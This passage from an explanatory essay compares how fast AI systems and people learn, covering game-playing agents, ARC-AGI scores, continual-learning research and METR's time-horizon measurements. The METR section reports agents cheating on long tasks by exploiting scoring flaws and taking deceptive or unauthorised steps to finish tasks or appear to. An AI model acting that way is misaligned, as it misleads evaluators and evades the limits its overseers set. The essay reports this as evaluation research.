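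People were therefore about 1,300 times faster at the smaller game. If hiding every visual cue slowed them 11-fold, as in the larger game, and slowed the program twofold, they would still be about 240 times faster. Nobody ran that comparison. People would also still have known about gravity and arrow keys, so the remaining difference could come from prior knowledge or from faster learning.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

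Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, instead gave human-like assumptions to a machine. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game consists of different kinds of object, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that objects affect each other only on contact. It starts by treating every set of rules it can express as equally likely, then updates these probabilities as it plays:

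$$p(\theta \mid s,a) \propto p(s \mid \theta,a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible set of rules, $s$ is what has happened in the game and $a$ is what the program did. Rules that predicted events well become more probable. EMPA uses the most probable rules to simulate the game and plan a route towards either winning or causing a collision between kinds of object it has not yet seen touch.

With ten kinds of object, EMPA has more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible games to choose from. If each observation ruled out half of the remaining games (one bit of information), about 125 observations would be enough to identify a single game. Good assumptions speed up learning by reducing the number of observations needed, and good exploration finds the informative ones. EMPA failed badly at many games when its planned exploration was replaced with random actions.

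Tsividis and colleagues tested programs and 300 people on 90 games, all displayed as plain coloured blocks. They scored learning efficiency by how many levels a player finished and how quickly. The program EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games and did better than people on about two-thirds of the games. A standard deep learning program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

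However, EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of finding them on the screen, and it described possible rules in a subset of the language the games were written in. It might do much worse in a world that fitted its assumptions less well.

One reader of Knoche's essay dismissed EMPA as evidence about deep learning because it isn't a neural network. Another answered that EMPA helps explain why people learn quickly, since an ordinary learning method with the right assumptions can learn as fast as people, and people learn slowly when they can't use their assumptions. This is a good argument for simple games, but it doesn't explain how a machine could acquire such assumptions itself, because EMPA's designers wrote them by hand.

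### Practising inside a world model

A program can also learn from fewer real attempts by practising inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment. The program first plays the real game and records each situation, action and any reward. It trains the world model to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and action. It then starts from a recorded situation and continues inside the model, where it can make many attempts without more real play. This practice makes the program more likely to choose actions with high predicted rewards. When the program returns to the real game, it reaches new situations and finds mistakes in the model, so it can update the model and repeat the process.

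EfficientZero V2, from 2024, also uses its world model to plan each move. It samples some possible actions, predicts what would follow, and runs more simulations of the promising ones. It also reanalyzes old recordings with its improved model to learn more from them. After the equivalent of two hours' play at each of 26 Atari games, its mean score was 2.43, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1. Its median was 1.29, and it beat the human benchmark on only 15 of the 26 games, so large wins on some games had pulled up the mean.

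Programs like this do worst when rewards are rare and depend on a long series of correct moves. Private Eye, a detective game in the set, is a classic example. If a program never reaches a reward, its world model can't learn what leads to one, whereas a person can guess what a key is for before using it. People also plan in large steps, such as fetching the key, while most world models predict the effect of one small action at a time.

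Extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations can help programs learn. An earlier program, Agent57, used them to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, a game that learning programs had long struggled with. But Agent57 needed far more than two hours of play per game.

World models have also worked in Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes thousands of decisions. In 2023 DreamerV3 became the first program to find one without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. In 2025 Dreamer 4 found diamonds without playing the real game during training. It learned a world model from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside the model. Earlier systems that imitated recordings used 100 times as much data and did worse.

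Dreamer 4 learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of players' mouse and keyboard actions even when only 100 of its 2,500 hours of Minecraft recordings included those actions. A future system might therefore learn mainly from ordinary video. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, much longer than a new player usually needs to find a diamond.

Byrnes has the same doubt about imagined practice as about repeated passes over text, and thinks comparisons between AI and people should count imagined practice. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, Byrnes would consider the 40 million important to understanding how it learns. A commenter suggested that people may run similar simulations unconsciously and much faster than real life, but Byrnes finds this implausible.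 His objection matters more for whether brains have a better learning method than for whether AI can learn from scarce experiments, since imagined trials could still be worthwhile if they use far fewer resources than real ones.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, a deep learning researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can get almost any level of skill by adding enough training or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. A simplified version of his formula for one task is

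$$\text{efficiency} \sim \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

One formula for intelligence gives a learner a high score if it can handle cases very different from those it has met, without much prior knowledge or practice. By this measure, a program could be superb at chess after 40 million games and still not be very intelligent. The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows how to measure all the relevant knowledge in a person or a language model.

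Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to avoid this problem by using puzzles that need only basic knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by acting, then use what they learn on harder levels.

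People without special training can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2 and every game in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, therefore puts human performance on the games at 100%, but this doesn't mean that each person can solve every game.

Models have improved quickly on all three tests. In June 2025 the best model in ARC Prize's comparison scored 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2, at $1.93 per task. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

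The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a model takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

$$\text{score}=\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. Thinking between actions doesn't count against the score. At launch the best model scored 0.37%, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. The table shows later results, including some from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

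| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098 and its 99.9% run cost $18,817. Even if the cheaper run had covered all 135 games, it would have cost about $139 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

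GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience of each game. In one run with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That baseline is the median number of actions among only the people who completed the level. It is easier to beat than the one The Decoder described at launch, the second-best of ten players. But if the median player took twice as many actions as the second-best, the change in baseline could raise a model's score at most fourfold, which is too little to explain a rise from below 1% to nearly 100%.

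### Why the scores rose so quickly

Memory explains part of the rise. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard setup. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect in an earlier model. The models were learning each game in context, but the standard setup discarded much of what they had worked out.

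Critics in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the high score relied on OpenAI's own software. Chollet answers in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test. A model using the adapter also seems easier to compare with people, who can remember why they made their last move. However, people had no scratch pad, and a model can store exact coordinates and rules far more easily than a person can remember them.

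Practice on similar games may explain another part of Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Guanghan Ning's private test, Witness, which also uses interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over the previous Opus model on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on this kind of game, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the gain came from already knowing more about such games rather than from learning faster.

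The puzzles may also favour people. A commenter on Knoche's essay cites the paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* to argue that these supposedly abstract tests depend on human visual priors. A person sees a square or a line at once. A language model given the grid as text receives it row by row, so in a grid 30 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are about 30 positions apart in the text. The model has to reconstruct the shape before it can work out the rule. Early low scores may therefore partly reflect difficulty recognising shapes.

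This objection makes today's high scores harder to interpret, though it can't explain them away. A model could have become faster at learning rules or acquired the visual assumptions that people already had. ARC-AGI-3 also has predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike most research. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Separating learning speed from prior knowledge

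Researchers could separate these explanations by writing sets of games that break ordinary assumptions, so that the games are equally unfamiliar to people and models. In one set, identical blocks might behave differently depending on what was above them, and pushing a block might move another on the far side of the screen. Every game in the set would follow these laws but have its own goal and layout. People and models would see the same coloured blocks, use scrambled controls and play 20 games one after another. Other groups would play matching games with ordinary laws.

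The researchers would count how many actions each learner needed per game and how quickly that number fell with practice. Suppose a model needed half as many actions as people in games with ordinary laws, but ten times as many in games with strange ones, even in the 20th game. Its advantage in ordinary games would then probably come from prior knowledge. If the model instead needed fewer actions than people in both sets of games and improved at least as quickly with practice, it would be hard to argue that people learn faster, at least in games.

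The laws would have to stay secret until the test and change with each new round, because companies could otherwise train models on similar games. Models would also have to keep their reasoning and notes from one game to the next. Without them, a model that learned the strange laws quickly in the first game might have to rediscover them in the second.

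## Whether models can keep learning after training

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are short enough for a model to learn each one within a single prompt, but a job goes on for months. Suppose a company hires a programmer to maintain its billing system and gives a model the same work. Both can read the documentation in the first week, though the model will finish sooner. After six months, the programmer knows which warnings to ignore, which changes tend to break invoices and which colleague overstates bugs, and she would struggle to write all of this down. The model still has the same parameters as on the first day, plus any notes it has kept.

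### What a model can learn from its prompt

In-context learning works very well for material that fits in a prompt. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on invented facts, such as one about a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model answered 4% of questions about these facts correctly on its own, and 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt. That grading was lenient, because it accepted answers that stated the fact without drawing the right conclusion. Under strict grading, the model still correctly answered 83% of questions that required it to apply similar facts, for example to work out whether a container made of the metal could hold liquid nitrogen.

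A prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, though. GPT-5.4, a comparison model in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), accepts a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, that is roughly nine working weeks of listening to people talk. An agent fills its prompt much sooner because it reads whole files and long error logs. Long prompts are also expensive. A standard model uses every earlier token to compute the next one, so later tokens take more computation. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), tokens late in a long context can cost up to seven times as much as early ones on leading open models.

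Models are also worse at using long inputs than their success at finding single facts suggests. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. As the inputs grew, models got worse at learning patterns from them and at keeping track of things that changed. In the billing system, a model might easily find the line where somebody altered a tax rate, but lose track of the current rate after a dozen alterations. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models did well on some long-context tasks, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder.

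Building a model for longer prompts can make it worse in other ways. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-context and short-context versions of two families of fairly small open models and found the long-context version significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. None of these tests included GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better. Even a model that used long prompts perfectly would keep nothing from them once the session ended.

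### What fine-tuning teaches

Models often learn less from fine-tuning, the obvious remedy, than people learn from the same material. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and models an imaginary ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. The learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as that Lincoln was better than Einstein, and had to say whether each was true. The two names in a pair always appeared in the same order. Han and McClelland then asked about the same pairs with the names swapped, such as whether Einstein was worse than Lincoln, and about pairs further apart in the ranking.

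Han and McClelland recruited 72 people and analysed the 54 who had learned the original statements well enough. They also fine-tuned three open models with about 70 billion parameters each. People needed about ten rounds of the eight statements to get 90% right, while fine-tuning took 35. The fine-tuned models eventually got all the original statements right, but on the test they scored 79% when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and 73% when it didn't. People scored 90% and 86% in the same two cases. On reversed statements, the fine-tuned models did no better than guessing.

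The most successful people had reorganised the material. More than half said they had kept a ranked list in mind while learning, although nobody had told them to. Those who did scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. The models had the original statements in their prompts and learned them within two rounds, faster than people, but still did worse on the test. When Han and McClelland instead gave one of the models a ranked list, which it hadn't produced itself, it answered almost perfectly.

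This is weaker evidence about long-term learning than it appears. People took the test after only a short break for arithmetic, and most said they still had the list in mind, which is closer to in-context learning than to remembering something months later. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and today's agents are much more used to writing notes for themselves.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found an even larger difference between the two ways of teaching a model. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With all the descriptions in its prompt, the model got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning on the same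 descriptions, it got almost none right. The training data included other celebrities whose names sometimes came last, and the fine-tuned model chose those names whatever the description said.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the material in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences. When they added these to the training data, fine-tuning worked about as well as putting everything in the prompt, and sometimes better. The extra computation does for the model roughly what making a ranked list did for people. However, when the training data stated only what broader category something belonged to, the model was still poor at working out that thing's other properties.

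Fine-tuning sometimes works better than in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages with exact grammar rules. Fine-tuning did better on new examples similar to the training data, and the two did equally well on less similar ones. Fine-tuning seems to be weakest on questions that present a fact from a different direction than the training text did, and such questions come up constantly in most jobs.

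### Why new training erases old skills

If the company fine-tunes its model on the billing system every night, it also risks damaging what the model could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because many skills share the same parameters. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient for the new material, meaning the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the error on it fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, with a size set by $\eta$. If an old skill has the gradient $g_{\text{old}}$, its error changes by about

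$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the old skill improves as well. When they point in opposing directions, the old skill gets worse. For example, making a closing symbol more likely at the end of a block would help with Tarn but hurt with Python, which doesn't use one. During pretraining, more Python examples soon correct the damage, but nothing corrects it if the new data contain only Tarn.

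O'Neill and colleagues measured how much a model with 4 billion parameters forgot when they trained it on 20 invented facts, one after another. When they repeated each fact in the same words, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts at the end. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it could answer 46%. In another experiment, the model remembered an old fact much better if it learned the later facts from varied examples, but how it had learned the old fact made no clear difference. Varied examples may have helped partly because they changed the parameters less.

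The model may still have stored the forgotten facts but lost access to them, although the evidence for this is indirect. Even when it failed every question about a fact, it usually assigned the original statement a higher probability than it had before training, and most of its wrong answers contained something from a later fact. Even with varied examples, the training also lowered the model's average score on 100 general test questions from 81% to 62%.

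*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes three ways to reduce forgetting: replaying old examples during new training, protecting the parameters that matter most to old skills, and adding new parameters for new tasks. Replay is simple, but a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually doesn't have the original training data. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) addresses this problem by having the model generate more examples from the few old ones available. The method then shrinks updates that conflict with the model's earlier answers. It reduced forgetting more than existing methods did, and within one family of models it worked better as the models got larger.

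Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to the parameters that score tokens that are rare in the new text. A one-line change to the training program removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion parameters. This is impressive for such a small change, but a system that trains every night for years would need to forget far less than these models still do.

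### Notes and lasting changes

A company can avoid this kind of forgetting by leaving the parameters unchanged and having the model keep notes. Many agents already do this within a task, summarizing the context when it gets long and continuing from the summary. *You don't need long context* reports that with frequent summaries, leading models lost little or no accuracy across a broad range of long tasks. So prompt size may matter less than it seems, at least within one task.

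Material in a prompt can also help to train the model. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has a worked example in its prompt. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The student thus learns to do the task without the example. Because it practises on its own answers, its parameters change less than they would if it copied answers from another source.

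A model with 7 billion parameters learned three skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged each skill once training on the next began. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It got 89% of questions fully right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% when it had the correct article in its prompt. The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still loses some older abilities. The method also depends on the model being good at in-context learning, so it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion parameters and better with larger ones.

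Other researchers change the parameters while the model is reading. In end-to-end test-time training, which Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, developed, the model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. After each block of about 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on that block:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

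Here $W_{i-1}$ is the adjustable parameters before the step, and $\ell_i$ is the average error in predicting the block. Only some parameters in the last quarter of the network change, and a fixed set beside them protects older knowledge. The original training optimizes the starting parameters so that the model learns well from such steps.

Given 128,000 tokens of text, a 3-billion-parameter model using the method predicted text slightly better than a standard model and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it found a password, number or code hidden in the text only 3–6% of the time, compared with 64–99% for the standard model. This is similar to a person remembering the point of a lecture but not its wording, and searchable notes could supply the details. The changes to the model's parameters are also discarded after each text, so the method isn't yet a way for a model to learn a job.

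*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current models to people with a form of amnesia that leaves old memories intact but prevents new ones from forming. It proposes a design called Hope, which has several sets of parameters that change at different speeds. The fast ones adapt to what the model has just read, and the slow ones preserve knowledge for longer. In one test, models learned two rarely spoken languages, Kalamang and Manchu, one after the other, and then translated both into English. Ordinary in-context learning lost nearly all the gains it had shown on each language separately, while a version of Hope with three extra speeds did almost as well as those separate results. The Hope models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only two languages, far less than a person learns in a year at work.

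### Comparing the methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same tests, mostly using a model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for three approaches. Scores for facts range from 0 to 1.

| Approach | Three unrelated tasks in turn | Facts that changed on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the instructions in the prompt | Accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back during the next task | Best score on changed facts, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 |
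| Self-distillation | All three final scores at or above their starting level | Score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Compressing material into small or temporary parameter changes | No steady improvement | Little effect |

Reinforcement learning was the best way to update some facts without damaging others, but it did badly when the feedback was noisy. No method was best in every situation, and the paper concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most situations. That conclusion is too harsh on notes in general. The instructions lost the financial skill because the program that rewrote them was rewarded only for the current task, and an agent could keep a separate file for each task. The self-distillation result also needs caution, because the teacher was an earlier version of the model and was not given the worked examples that Shenfeld and colleagues had used.

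Both notes and training helped with a more realistic task, in which an agent carried out a chain of steps in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A growing file of advice raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32% to 47%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the smaller model's success from zero to 40%. Hardly any attempts at ten-step chains succeeded with either method.

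### Whether notes are enough

Kokotajlo's combination of stored files and regular updates looks sufficient for much ordinary work. A file can hold a customer's preferences, the reason for an odd setting and the steps for closing the monthly accounts. In the test on natural disasters, having the right article in the prompt worked slightly better than the best training method. Notes are also easy to check, correct and copy to other agents.

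However, the model in that test always received the right article. In a job, an agent has to suspect that something is relevant before looking for it. An experienced programmer may feel uneasy about a harmless-looking change because it resembles five past failures, none of which she could have found with a keyword search. The agent could read all its notes every time, but models get worse at spotting patterns as the text grows. It could also condense its notes into general lessons, like the ranked list in the chess experiment. But if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, some ideas make sense only after the learner itself has changed.

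Notes will probably be enough for jobs where most of what matters can be written down, and I expect this includes much office work. It is plausible that deep expertise requires changes to the model, but the direct evidence for this comes mostly from small models and clumsy notes.

A trial lasting six months or more could show whether a model can master a job by keeping notes or must also have its parameters updated. A company would give the same demanding job to new hires and to two copies of a leading model. Both copies could keep notes, but one would also have its parameters updated each night from its own work, while the other could spend the same amount of computation on improving its notes. Every month, the people and both copies would attempt new problems that no single note could answer, and the researchers would check whether the updated copy had lost any older skills. If the copy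 with fixed parameters kept improving as fast as the people, notes would be enough for that job. If it stopped improving while the updated copy and the people continued, expertise would require changes to the model's parameters. If both copies stalled, the trial would show only that current methods of updating a model don't work well enough either.

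## AI on research tasks with a clear measure of success

Testing whether AI can master a job would take months, but its performance on many research tasks can be measured within hours. For example, a laboratory can ask an agent to make a program run faster and have a computer time the result. Agents do their best research work on tasks like this, where someone has set the goal and the scoring method in advance.

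### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 60% on one test may reflect more skill than 80% on an easier one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizons, which put models on a common scale by rating each task according to how long it takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the easiest take a few seconds. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a task that takes about eight hours, in which the programmer has to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips.

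METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person took two hours and another took eight, the task would count as four hours long. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is equivalent to

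$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{k}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, so a task ten times shorter has four times the odds of success. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the odds would reach 16 to 1, or 94%, at about seven minutes. But METR doesn't publish figures for such high success rates, because estimating them would require many more short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A model whose horizon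 rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours.

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average, so an agent's chances can differ between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it between the two extremes of Narayanan's consistent and erratic agents.

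### The trend in time horizons

METR first measured a doubling time of seven months for time horizons, or a little over threefold growth a year. Its more recent fit, for models since 2023, gives 129 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the time horizons from METR's data for models released up to April 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
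|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

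METR estimated that the best public models of early spring could complete tasks that take humans about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, and tasks that take about 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The first figure matches Opus 4.6 and the second matches Gemini 3.1 Pro, so no single public model had both. For Mythos Preview, METR claimed only "at least" 16 hours, because it considers longer estimates unreliable.

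In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. The first objection matters less for work that a computer can check, because a laboratory can discard the failures.

The growth rate of METR’s time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that allowing for errors in the human times and for failed human attempts changes the doubling time by at most 10%. But counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be biased, however, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people. It would then have underestimated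 the length of those tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the graph indicates.

### Why METR ran out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that are too hard for a model to find the length at which it starts to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. Once a model can do some of those, almost no tasks are left to set an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates for such models more. In March, METR (2026) found a mistake in its curve fitting, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

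Adding harder tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. The alternative is to estimate how long people would take, but then the task's length is uncertain.

Agents also sometimes cheat. METR reviewed runs that had passed its automatic checks on tasks longer than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of these successes illegitimate. An agent might, for example, exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps to finish them, or to look as if they had. METR has people check suspicious runs and correct the scores, but any cheating they miss counts as a success. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of false successes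 can change the estimate substantially.

By June, cheating had made it impossible to place GPT-5.6 Sol on the graph. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

In November METR published a new version of its time horizon graph with much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially.

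### Time horizons on a laboratory's own tasks

Models do much worse on the work that AI companies give them. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

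These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If three and six hours are typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes, so OpenAI's agents became able to do much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

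Naam calculates similar 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He estimates that figures based on METR's test overstate the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Part of the difference arises because METR times professionals who have never seen the code before, while somebody who works with it every day might be up to ten times faster. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, although Naam accounts for this in his OpenAI figure.

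So a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean an agent can take over 12 hours of a researcher's work. Naam is right about that, but the 50% figures from OpenAI don't support his broader claim that real-world progress is much slower than the graph implies.

### Speeding up a training program

Anthropic's training-speed test uses a small language model that trains on an ordinary processor. An AI agent gets the training code and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It can rewrite and time the code any number of times, so the test is a small version of the research cycle, except that the agent doesn't choose the goal.

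The speed-up rose from roughly threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. In between, Clark lists averages of 16.5-fold for Opus 4.5 in November and 30-fold for Opus 4.6 in February. These models can be compared fairly because they all started from the same code, but it is harder to say how far they have surpassed people. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. If each further fourfold gain took as long, that person would reach 52-fold in 11 to 23 hours, though later gains are usually harder to find. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

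A program that experts have already improved is much harder to speed up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models a record-setting program from March 2026 to improve, and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation.

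METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement. It then calculated the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same gain. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. This break-even budget ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models. These figures depend on an uncertain estimate of the human cost, and newer models may do better. But METR had found a similar pattern in an earlier study, which compared models from 2024 with 61 experts on seven machine learning research tasks. Agents did better than people when both had two hours, but people gained more from extra time.

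The code for a leading laboratory's largest training runs is probably more like the speedrun than Anthropic's test program, because specialists have already removed most of the waste. Agents could still save a lot of time on new experiments, where nobody has yet tried to make the code efficient.

### Reproducing papers and fine-tuning models

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. The agent installs the software, runs the code and answers questions about the output. When the test came out in September 2024, the best system scored about 21.5% on the hardest set. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95.5% by December 2025, and one of the test's creators declared it solved. This work is useful and takes up a good deal of researchers' time. But since the agent starts with the paper's own code, a high score doesn't show that it could reconstruct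 an experiment from a written description or notice that the experiment was badly designed.

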